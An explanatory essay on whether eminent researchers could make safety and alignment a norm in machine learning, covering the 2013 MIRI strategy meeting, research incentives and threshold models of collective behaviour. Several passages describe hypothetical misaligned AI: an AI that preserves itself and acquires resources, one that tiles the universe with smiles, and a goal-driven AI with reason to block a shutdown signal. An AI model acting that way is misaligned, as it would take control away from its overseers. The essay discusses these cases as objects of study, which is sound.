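# Can Friendly AI researchers change the norms of machine learning?

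## Friendly AI, machine learning and what counts as a change of norms

Friendly AI is an early name for artificial intelligence designed to benefit people and not harm them, however capable it becomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the idea at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), and most researchers now call the work AI alignment or, more broadly, AI safety. The people who first took up the problem faced a social difficulty as well as a technical one, because they were few, they worked mostly outside computer-science departments, and other people would probably build the systems that worried them. Those people turned out to be machine-learning researchers, who write programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

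One proposed way round the difficulty came up in a 2013 strategy conversation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the first organisation devoted to Friendly AI. The idea was that if highly respected AI researchers adopted safety-minded methods, their colleagues would follow. Judging that theory takes some knowledge of what Friendly AI required of researchers, how those researchers earn one another's respect, and what would count as a change in their norms.

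### What Friendly AI meant

Yudkowsky applied the term to AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to all more advanced systems, including those far more capable than any person. He defined it by the AI's behaviour and left open what mechanism would produce that behaviour, but he ruled out some shortcuts. A solution could not depend on the AI being dim or misinformed, because it would stop working as the AI improved, and designers should assume that they could not restrain the AI by force. He discussed the stock example of an AI that is asked to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the solar system into computer hardware to do it. Everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is unfriendly. He hoped to build an AI that fully understood whatever in people makes that judgement.

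Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave a later and narrower version in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, when Luke Muehlhauser directed MIRI and Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They described the task as encoding human values in the AI's utility function, the rule by which it scores possible outcomes and chooses between them. They argued that an AI with almost any final goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with nearly any goal, and that greater intelligence does not bring kinder goals. A very capable AI with carelessly chosen goals would therefore compete with people for what they need, and would probably win. They preferred an AI that works out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser to one that permanently holds today's values, because machines built that way by the ancient Greeks would have kept ancient Greek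 morality.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom also considered locking the AI up. They argued, in part, that one careful team confining its powerful AI would not solve the problem, because rival teams would probably be close behind and might be less careful.

Yudkowsky had already worked through that point in 2001. He reasoned that if research ability decides which project leads, the leaders are probably the people best able to handle Friendliness. If money matters more than ability, safety depends on how widely the AI community accepts a workable theory of Friendliness. The more projects are tied for the lead, the more the whole community has to be aware of the problem. He expected Friendliness to take relatively little work, with at least ten times fewer programmer-hours than the rest of the AI. But he made an exception for a world with so much computing power that blind search works as well as careful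 design for producing AI. In that world, a project that skipped the Friendliness work would finish first, and humanity might get by with ten leading projects but not with a hundred.

That estimate was an untested prediction from his own design theory. Modern machine learning, in which an optimisation procedure uses enormous computing power to find the program, looks more like his exception than the case he planned for. If so, the burden of following a safety norm is greater than he hoped, and researchers are more tempted to leave it to others.

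He did not want a law to enforce Friendliness. He thought legislators would pick the theory that sounded most plausible to them, and a court could not check the things that matter. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts so that it is easier to understand and repair. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do this without a law, while those who don't will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how a project was going, and described his institute as trying to "evangelize" other projects. One attraction of persuasion was that it could do some good before its advocates had gained any particular amount of power.

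Oddly, this early plan gives no weight to eminence. Yudkowsky scorned handing the question to a review board of "elderly but distinguished scientists", and put more trust in whoever was running the most advanced projects.

### From Friendliness to alignment

The vocabulary changed in 2014. That December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The same year, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, spoke in an interview about the "value alignment problem". Recollections differ on who thought of the word first.

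*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) quotes Russell as saying that the problem would need solving even for relatively unintelligent systems. In later wording, repeated in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he said that people may inadvertently give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". A machine-learning researcher can recognise that description without believing anything about superintelligence. MIRI's agenda for machine-learning systems also moved closer to the field's existing interests. Taylor et al. (2016) laid out eight research areas and remarked that many already interested the larger machine-learning community.

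This made the subject easier for researchers to join, but also harder to measure. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides alignment into "aimability", getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, and "goalcraft", choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. It classes nearly all technical alignment work as aimability. Friendly AI had covered both in 2001. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats alignment as one branch of AI safety, alongside research on controlling AI systems and interpreting their inner workings, and traces the whole tradition back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that "value alignment" still has no agreed meaning.

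The words "alignment" and "safety" have also changed in respectability. The essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* recounts a conversation with a researcher who claimed to do "just" alignment, and none of "that crazy safety stuff". Its author thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. More papers on "alignment" can therefore mean that researchers have taken up the old concern, or that they have relabelled work they were already doing.

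### The early advocates and their standing

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until 2013. He never attended college, as Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes, and he published largely online, much of it on the discussion site Less Wrong. By one contemporary count, the institute's fellows and associates produced five peer-reviewed publications between 2000 and 2011. These were three book chapters and two papers at a small conference on human-level AI, with none at a main machine-learning conference.

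Private donors funded the institute. Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff that February. They put their expenses at around $500,000 a year and their income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. They said they were trying to publish more to gain prestige and contact with the wider intellectual community. Karnofsky told them that he saw few impressive achievements, and that the publications they did have were in philosophy.

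He suggested an obvious remedy. If the institute had real insight into AI, it could prove it in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation. The staff were reluctant, because general knowledge about how to build advanced AI might help someone build an unfriendly one. It was awkward for them to try to lead the field by example when they thought it dangerous to publish the results that would have won them respect from AI researchers.

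A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky repeated the complaint about endorsements. He added that output per person seemed low and that core staff seemed more occupied with Less Wrong posts and "rationality training". Karnofsky was not an AI specialist and had said so, but Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the criticisms were either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing.

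For most of the first decade, machine-learning researchers had no professional reason to imitate the people making the argument, though there were exceptions. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), a conversation between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, Tallinn quotes Moshe Looks, whom he describes as Google's lead developer of general AI, as urging AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Bostrom had a post at Oxford, though in philosophy. Russell was an insider whose textbook many AI researchers had studied from, but his public statements on alignment date from 2014 onward.

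### How machine-learning researchers earn respect

Much of the competition in the field is over benchmarks, which are public sets of test problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare a new method with the old ones. The best-known is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 three researchers from Toronto entered its annual competition with a neural network that failed to get the right label in five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next-best entry. They presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, and the paper became one of the most cited in computer science. Within months of the conference, Google had bought their small company and hired them.

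Machine-learning researchers ordinarily build their careers on papers, which they publish chiefly at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Volunteer reviewers, many of them authors themselves, reject most submissions. They commonly ask whether a method is new and whether it beats earlier methods on the usual benchmarks. Universities and companies look at accepted papers and the citations they attract when hiring, and a good post brings students and computing power, which make another strong result more likely.

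Suppose a doctoral student has a training method that raises a benchmark score by two points. She could submit now, or spend two months finding out whether the trained system misbehaves in situations unlike its training data. If the reviewers don't ask for that test, she gains little from the extra work, and another group may publish first. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote more generally that economic incentives and scientific curiosity both favour speed over safety. They quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that scientists pursue a "technically sweet" idea and argue about what to do with it only afterwards.

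A safety norm would have to compete with these rewards or use them. A researcher who turns a safety problem into a benchmark gives colleagues a score to improve and a paper to write, even if they aren't worried about safety. The field had already partly accommodated safety research by 2021. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) found that AI safety had no independent conference, but that NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI regularly hosted safety workshops. Workshops give people a place to meet and present, but hiring committees usually give a workshop paper less weight than one in the main conference.

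### Norms, beliefs and habits

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should do, backed by approval or disapproval. The easiest way to recognise one is to see how people react when somebody breaks it. Most machine-learning researchers write in Python, but this is a habit rather than a norm, because a colleague who prefers another language meets at worst some inconvenience. Tuning a system on the test problems and then reporting the score as if it were honest does break a norm. In 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet competition barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had used several accounts to check its results against the hidden test images more often than the rules allowed.

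A belief differs from both because a person can hold it alone and do nothing about it. A whole laboratory might privately think advanced AI is dangerous while each member assumes the others would find it odd to say so. The belief would then be common without being a norm. Conversely, people can follow a rule because their colleagues or employers expect it, even if they think it is pointless.

For this reason it helps to keep apart four levels at which a field can change:

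- What researchers believe. Someone who trains game-playing systems comes to think that a capable enough system with a slightly wrong objective could do serious damage. She may tell nobody.
- What they say should be done. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) cites a survey in which 48% of respondents wanted more emphasis on minimising the societal risks of AI. Giving that answer commits a researcher to nothing on Monday morning.
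- What they do in their work. Companies such as OpenAI train models towards outputs that people prefer, a method known as RLHF, and *Safety without alignment* (2023) describes alignment techniques of this sort as being in broad use.
- What the field's institutions require. In 2020 NeurIPS told authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their research.

The levels can change independently. Yudkowsky's remark about modular code gives an example of a rule that changes how the work looks without changing the understanding behind it. An author can write an impact statement the night before the deadline without changing anything about the project. A company can also use a safety-minded method every day even though nobody there would object if it stopped, in which case the practice is widespread but not yet a norm.

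### Which level moved, and who moved it

Two questions therefore apply to every piece of evidence about the theory: which of the four levels changed, and whether eminent advocates changed it. The second question matters because the theory claims that respected researchers go first and others follow because of them. Showing that the field became more concerned with safety after a famous person spoke up would not be enough, since that person may have spoken up because opinion was already changing.

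A rival explanation is any other cause that could have produced the same change. Profit is a strong candidate, since a model that follows instructions and doesn't insult its users is easier to sell. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes a critic, Dai, who wrote in 2025 that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Laws and public accidents can have the same effect on researchers. Progress in AI can too, because a risk that seemed far-fetched when programs could barely label photographs is easier to take seriously when they can write software.

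These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions. If eminent researchers caused a change, it should appear first among people close to them, such as students and co-authors, and should persist even if it somewhat disadvantages those who adopt it. If profit caused it, we would expect companies to adopt the methods that improve their products and neglect the ones that only make them safer. If a new law caused it, researchers should change what they do at about the date the law takes effect, whether or not anyone they admire has said anything about it. Often there will be more than one cause, for instance when a respected researcher develops a method and companies then spread it because customers like the result. In that case the researcher deserves credit for the method, but its spread is poor evidence that colleagues were following the researcher's example.

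## The theory and the 2013 dispute over it

The hope that respected researchers could change machine learning depends on several things happening in order. Suppose a professor famous for her image-recognition systems starts to worry about how they behave in situations unlike their training data, and begins testing for this before she publishes. Her next system does well, and colleagues who want similar results copy her procedure, including the tests. Her students take the habit to their own laboratories. When she and they review papers for conferences, they ask authors who skipped the tests to explain why. After some years, testing is the norm in the field and a paper without it looks careless.

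Nobody in the 2013 conversation at MIRI set out all of these steps. Holden Karnofsky came closest when he proposed that MIRI convince working AI researchers that the danger was real and persuade them to be careful and to work on it. A later essay, *Reshaping the AI Industry*, is more explicit. It predicts that once advocates have won over the top researchers, the rest of the field will soon adopt the same views. The idea is still popular. When interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked how AI safety might prevent disaster, spreading a safety mindset through AI research was one of the four main answers.

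### What each step assumes

The professor has to be open to persuasion and have something to adopt, and in 2013 there wasn't much to adopt. Stuart Russell thought the key obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Without one, a researcher could accept the arguments about advanced AI and still not know what to do differently in her own work.

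She then has to succeed with the new method, so it can't put her at too much of a disadvantage. *Reshaping the AI Industry* imagines a complete solution to alignment that makes training a model take 10% more computing power, and doubts that the whole field would bother to use it. A commenter on the 2012 essay *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* described a worse problem. The field rewards impressive demonstrations, so researchers who avoid the work behind them get less prestigious jobs and have less influence over the best students. Cautious researchers could therefore lose the standing that was supposed to make others follow them. Established professors can withstand this loss better than beginners can, which gives beginners a good reason not to copy them.

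Colleagues also have to copy the part of her work that makes systems safer, not only the part that raises scores. If they can use her network design without her tests, many will. They also have to keep respecting her when the technology changes. *Reshaping the AI Industry* concedes that most of the leading researchers in the older tradition of hand-written symbolic AI lost their position when machine learning took over, but considers it unlikely that another such change would undo the advocates' gains.

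Students and reviewers can spread the practice only if the students get good jobs and the reviewers broadly agree. One professor reviews a tiny fraction of the papers submitted to a large conference, and a company that doesn't submit its work can ignore her standards. A doctorate commonly takes about five years, so a practice needs a decade or more to pass from a professor to her students and then to their students, and advanced AI might arrive before then.

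A person can be quite optimistic about every step of the theory and still doubt that the whole will work. Suppose there are five steps: adoption, success, imitation, training and reviewing, and a settled expectation across the field. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about one time in six. The 70% is only an illustration, and the process could stop partway and still do some good, since a few careful laboratories are better than none.

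### The meeting of 27 October 2013

Five people met that day to argue about MIRI's strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser worked for MIRI. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei was a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of GiveWell, had called the meeting because he kept having conversations with Steinhardt and Amodei about how bad MIRI's strategy was.

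MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript and a list of disagreements that all five participants had approved. MIRI had edited and paraphrased the transcript, so its wording isn't always exactly what people said. Steinhardt drafted the list, Yudkowsky supplied his own versions of several views he thought it expressed poorly, and the group dropped a couple of points because they couldn't agree on the phrasing. None of the five was then an eminent AI researcher. When they disagreed about how eminent researchers work, Yudkowsky said he was curious what Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, would say.

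Yudkowsky thought that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem and wouldn't start, so MIRI should do the work itself. He had never had much hope of approaching an AI project thirty years later and handing it results that would make its system safe. For that to work, the project would need to have worked from the beginning with far more concern than any existing one. He thought of the people MIRI was gathering mainly as researchers, not as people who would influence others.

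Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for that. He said it "needs to become a field like string theory", with a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics, and that a team trained personally by Yudkowsky had no chance. Yudkowsky replied that he would like the idea more if he could see how everyone could know how to build a Friendly AI without anyone knowing how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. He reckoned that only about a tenth of the work concerned the AI's goals, and that the rest was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing that part, he said, would help people who didn't care about safety. Karnofsky answered that people had recognised dangerous technologies before and agreed to hold back until they were ready. He gave no examples, and said later in the meeting that it would be good to find some.

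### How early safety has to go in

How many people the advocates must persuade depends partly on when developers can add safety to a system. Muehlhauser compared advanced AI to autopilot software, where engineers choose a different design from the start because they want guarantees about its behaviour. He thought the quickest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other narrow algorithms, which is very different from a system designed to provide such guarantees.

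Steinhardt wasn't convinced that safety had to be built in from the start. He described a sliding scale in which the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add the results. On this scale, building safety in from the ground up takes the least technical work but much more outreach.

This trade-off matters a lot for the theory because it affects who has to adopt a safety method. If developers can apply the method to a nearly finished system, only the few companies with the most powerful systems have to use it. A method that dictates the design from the start has to reach everyone whose work might end up in such a system. Yudkowsky believed that safety had to go in early and that outreach wouldn't work, which on Steinhardt's scale leaves him little choice but to build the system himself.

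The two sides were closer on some details. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might sell in ten or twenty years, trained by statistical methods, whose internal workings nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put one into a Friendly AI if people understood the learning algorithm and the component made no decisions about what to do. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about parts that let a system modify itself, because one mistake there could permanently change its purpose.

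They disagreed more deeply about whether a competent AI would tend to be a safe one. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had made people happy on the last 10,000 occasions because that was its only way of making them smile. Once it became powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it tiled the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. An AI that can make people smile in ordinary life needs a detailed model of what pleases them, and they thought it would be odd for such an AI to have so crude a goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between making people happy and producing smiles, but the programmers had misunderstood the AI.

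Amodei suggested that an AI's safety might be somewhat correlated with whether it works at all. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but didn't accept that an AI must be safe in order to work. If Amodei was right, ordinary engineering would remove many of the dangers, and nobody would need to change the field's norms to get that benefit. If Yudkowsky was right, a researcher could have a brilliant career without ever running into the problem of safety, and her colleagues would learn nothing about it from her success.

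### Whether academics could help

Yudkowsky was pessimistic about academics because he had repeatedly seen people propose designs for Friendly AI without asking how the designs could fail, a question any computer-security specialist would ask. Karnofsky thought this happened in any subject people took up casually. In his view, academics lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem by how much it matters, but if something else drew them to Friendly AI, they would bring their usual habits of criticism.

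Amodei objected that the argument was circular, because Yudkowsky was judging other people's ability by their work in a field that barely existed. He asked for an example outside Friendly AI where Yudkowsky had shown this skill and others hadn't, but didn't get one. Steinhardt said it would be equally unreasonable to judge Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine-learning algorithm, since he had never spent time learning to. Karnofsky admitted that neither his own explanation nor Yudkowsky's was testable as it stood.

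The dispute puzzled Muehlhauser, because he thought of much of his daily work as engaging academia, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT. The discussion then turned to which academics MIRI should approach. Karnofsky wanted it to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics would pay attention, notably mathematicians. This difference matters a lot for the theory, because a mathematician's approval does little to change what machine-learning reviewers expect.

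Yudkowsky said that a lot of his strategy came from the failure of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, to engage academics. He also brought up Leo Szilard's struggle to get people to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Amodei had looked at some of Foresight's technical ideas and wasn't impressed. Academics may therefore have turned Foresight away because they found its science weak, which would be a less gloomy explanation.

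They also disagreed about how to hand a problem over to academics. Amodei thought MIRI only needed to describe its problems in plain English and explain why they mattered, and academics would do the rest. Yudkowsky expected that he would have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else could take it up. Steinhardt partly agreed with Yudkowsky, and thought many researchers would be willing to finish an easy paper if MIRI had already done most of the work.

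The end of the meeting was a small test of Amodei's view. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that pursues a goal but doesn't interfere when someone tries to switch it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that halts whenever it reads a particular signal. Yudkowsky said this avoided the difficulty, because an AI with a goal would have a reason to stop the signal from arriving. After a long exchange, Steinhardt said he understood the problem but didn't think it was the right one to work on yet. So Yudkowsky did get the problem across in plain English, though to a patient and sympathetic listener.

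Steinhardt had also misunderstood the problem MIRI was then promoting, the "Löbian obstacle". This is a logical difficulty that arises when an AI tries to prove that a modified version of itself will reason soundly. He had heard Yudkowsky say several times that it wasn't a big obstacle to AI, and thought he meant it was a small one. Yudkowsky meant that it might never come up, and he valued the problem because it was precise enough for outsiders to work on. Researchers who had only glanced at MIRI's papers were likely to miss this too, since Steinhardt had missed it after several conversations.

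### What they predicted

Some of these disagreements were about the future, so later events can help settle them. One was about teaching an AI what people want. Steinhardt expected researchers to have plenty of incentive to solve this before AI became superhuman, because people would want AI systems to pursue goals too complicated to write down by hand. Yudkowsky asked, "Great! Who's working on it?" Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in thirty years.

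Steinhardt then thought of a partial counterexample, in which researchers were having an expert drive a vehicle while a program inferred the driver's goals. Yudkowsky hadn't heard of this work. He objected that the programmers had told the program in advance which road features might matter, and he expected commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction.

Although the thirty years from the meeting don't end until 2043, companies already train models to produce outputs that people prefer, so on a loose reading Yudkowsky has lost. But he may have meant an AI that could work out human values well enough for people to trust it with enormous power, and customers may be satisfied with much less. Steinhardt was also making a claim about ordinary incentives, and to test it we need to know whether the people who developed these methods were already worried about safety.

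Another prediction concerned transparency, meaning how well people can understand what goes on inside a system. Yudkowsky said that AI researchers had always looked first for algorithms that work, only then tried to interpret them, and used them anyway if that proved too hard. Steinhardt thought that getting a system to work and understanding it went together, because programmers can't debug a system without some idea of what it is doing. Amodei thought the debate depended on this point. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought.

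Yudkowsky's account has held up better on researchers' priorities. Large neural networks now dominate the field, although nobody can explain in much detail how they reach their answers. But he didn't foresee their success. In 2013 he thought neural networks had lost out to techniques that were easier to understand, and Steinhardt had to tell him that they were "the hottest thing around".

Amodei had also suggested that a watershed would come, when people agreed that advanced AI was close and everybody began to take the danger seriously. Karnofsky thought this was possible, but not the only way the field could change. Yudkowsky preferred to assume that things would go on as they were.

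An AI researcher's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, fits Amodei's prediction fairly well. AI safety was becoming a legitimate research area when the researcher started a doctorate, but the next big change came from language models, which made the problems look practical. *Diary of a Doomer* describes the safety research that had entered the mainstream by then as a sanitised version that left out the risk of extinction. Later, professors who had been in the field at least as long as the author began to express serious concern about extinction. This is one person's memory of their colleagues. So far as it is accurate, it counts somewhat against the theory, because progress in AI seems to have changed researchers' minds after years of argument from inside the field had failed to.

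Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could convince most top AI researchers of the "fragility of value", the claim that a future that leaves out even a small part of what people value could be worth almost nothing. Amodei thought the whole field would agree that an AI could in principle have a worthless goal, but Yudkowsky considered that a weaker claim. Yudkowsky also thought governments could not understand AI risk. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, and said that powerful people readily support caution about a technology once someone points out its national security implications.

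### Cultural distance and credibility

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser continued the argument on 21 January 2014, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in summary. Muehlhauser blamed his difficulties on "inferential distance", the gap between what a listener knows and what they would need to know to follow the argument. AI researchers told him that AI was 300 years away, and when he asked why, he found that they had never studied the question and didn't want to spend time on it. Steinhardt defended them, saying that they had the same problems to work on whether AI was 30 or 100 years away.

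He thought that cultural distance and poor communication might be bigger obstacles. Researchers already accepted that badly engineered systems cause harm and that people rely more and more on autonomous ones, so he would start there. He disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website but still thought the problem was really important, and he didn't think other researchers had to be convinced of those claims either. They needed a well-defined next problem and preferably a way to measure progress on it, because "people tend to work on what they can evaluate".

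Muehlhauser had already drafted a similar pitch under the name "trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people were unenthusiastic because they thought it would lead researchers to work on things of little value. Muehlhauser had some sympathy with this concern because of his experience at MIRI's workshops. People who treated the problems as interesting logic puzzles could work all day on something that looked relevant but was useless for Friendly AI, while those who kept asking how an AI would use the result had made by far the most progress. MIRI was judging the usefulness of its own kind of research, and Steinhardt doubted that decision theory, one of its main topics, was relevant at all. Still, a pitch that recruits people without changing their reasons for working can easily lead to more papers that do little for safety.

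Steinhardt also said that much of Yudkowsky's writing wasn't clear or concise, and that it was better at evangelising for a view than at persuading sceptical researchers.

Russell gave a similar diagnosis a month later, and he had the standing that MIRI's staff lacked. GiveWell recorded him saying that for years concern about advanced machines had been confined to science fiction and a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials. Researchers sometimes took warnings as technophobic attacks on their field, and they had more immediate work to do. But Russell's standing hadn't been enough to interest his colleagues either. He ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s, and came away thinking that few of them cared to discuss where major advances would lead in the long run. He now suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two on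 a retreat working out a technical framework. Publishing it and getting some useful results would take a few years, and then government funders might pay for a full programme.

The fringe reputation lasted. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2017) reported that many of the machine-learning researchers he talked to didn't know people were trying to reduce the risks from superintelligence. One had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and of everything connected with him, including effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. This researcher said that Yudkowsky's page *So you want to be a seed AI programmer* was clearly the work of a crank. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he wouldn't permanently disqualify anyone for having one. Kaufman himself at first took the page for a parody.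 Yudkowsky, who wrote it in 2003, when he was 24, told Kaufman that he regarded it much as a scientist might regard an old paper, as something he wouldn't say now but wouldn't retract either.

One researcher's contempt is weak evidence about a whole field, but it does suggest how the theory could work in reverse. If researchers copy people they respect, they may also avoid anything they associate with people they don't, so a young researcher who takes up safety risks looking like a follower of someone their colleagues don't respect. A bad first impression may also be hard to repair. *Reshaping the AI Industry* summarises research on public opinion which found that attempts to change well-informed people's beliefs usually fail, and that a failed attempt makes the next one harder. Such people respond better to a change of emphasis among things they already believe, which is close to what Steinhardt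 had recommended.

Safety researchers have since created some of the distance themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says the community built a "parallel universe" for its work outside traditional peer review. Machine-learning researchers also rely heavily on preprints, but some safety researchers are reluctant to write papers at all because they expect human-level AI to arrive too soon for papers to be worth the time.

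### Norms and outside constraints

The 2013 participants argued about whether AI researchers would listen, but said little about how persuasion compares with rules. Seth Baum compared the two in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). He called regulations, institutional policies and financial incentives "extrinsic measures". They act on researchers from outside, generally on the premise that researchers would otherwise choose differently, so somebody has to check that people comply and punish those who don't. "Intrinsic measures" make researchers themselves want to build beneficial AI. Baum thought most efforts had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones were at least as important.

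He didn't treat them as alternatives, because people's attitudes to a rule affect whether it works. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs succeed with hardly any enforcement. A constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags, because doing so would become a protest against the ban. Yudkowsky had earlier objected to a Friendliness law because programmers who didn't understand it would comply only in appearance. On this view, his objection is a reason to change attitudes before or while passing the law.

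Baum's intrinsic measures include cultivating social norms in AI communities, framing messages in ways that appeal to researchers, stigmatising AI that isn't beneficial, and choosing messengers researchers respect. A respected messenger has to make colleagues listen, which is easier than what the professor at the start of this section has to do, which is build a better system by safer methods and wait for colleagues to copy it. But the messenger may change only what people say and not what they do. Baum found little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI and drew his examples from subjects such as environmental protection. His paper therefore gives reasons to expect norms and messengers to matter among AI researchers, but doesn't measure whether they do.

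### What the participants did next

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met again on 16 January 2014, and MIRI published the discussion as *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). In February, within about four months of the first meeting, Steinhardt and one of Karnofsky's colleagues at GiveWell interviewed Russell, the sort of insider MIRI's critics had wanted it to approach. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became a major funder of AI safety.

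Funding on that scale is a rival explanation for much of what followed, because it can pay for students, conferences and jobs whether or not eminent researchers set an example. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly account of the movement, attributes the movement's rise inside leading companies during the 2010s partly to its close ties to major donors. The companies' involvement then helped bring the movement into the mainstream in the 2020s, once generative AI had become popular.

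From 2013, MIRI concentrated on mathematical research and on trying to help the young alignment field outside MIRI start well. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to research with much more engineering. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans.

MIRI settled on a new strategy in 2023 and explained the decision in January 2024 (MIRI 2024). Policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. If governments wouldn't go that far, MIRI wanted them to build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

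MIRI gave two kinds of reasons. The first was that it thought the alignment field very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. The second was that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking those present for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's new chief executive, who attended, wrote that MIRI wouldn't have predicted such interest at the start of the year. Karnofsky's guess in 2013 about whether politicians would pay attention had been better than Yudkowsky's.

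MIRI's reasons for changing strategy don't count against trying to persuade AI researchers. It had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time. It also reported that machine-learning researchers were taking extinction more seriously, and that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent people in the field, "seemed pivotal". If so, eminent researchers did change what others believed and were willing to say. But MIRI offered no measurements, and it said the release of ChatGPT had helped cause the same shift. MIRI now listed AI researchers among the groups that might influence policymakers, whereas Karnofsky had wanted them to influence one another.

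Yudkowsky and Soares continued the new approach with a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, had disagreed with the change. In a dissent attached to the 2024 announcement, she argued that MIRI had more to contribute through research in the medium to long term. She thought that influencing decision-makers in AI laboratories and building a consensus among researchers about the risks were more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

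## Models of how norms change in a scientific field

Lisa Thiergart hoped to build a consensus among AI researchers about the risks. Such a consensus might not change how they work, because people often look at what their colleagues are doing before they act on their own views. Sociologists and philosophers have modelled this process, mostly with riots, birth control and child marriage in mind rather than machine learning. Their models give fairly clear but partly conflicting answers about how much influence a few eminent people can have.

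### Waiting for others to go first

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) considers choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each one. A rioter, for example, is less likely to be arrested if the crowd is large. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before he or she will.

Granovetter applied his threshold model to strikes, migration and leaving boring lectures, and it fits a safety practice fairly well. A researcher takes a risk by running extra tests when nobody else does. Once half of her colleagues run them, she can use their software, and reviewers may wonder why she hasn't run them.

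His simplest crowd has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins and the riot ends. The two crowds differ by only one person, but newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

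Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are x or lower. The general rule is then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). If 60% have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next round. The spread stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

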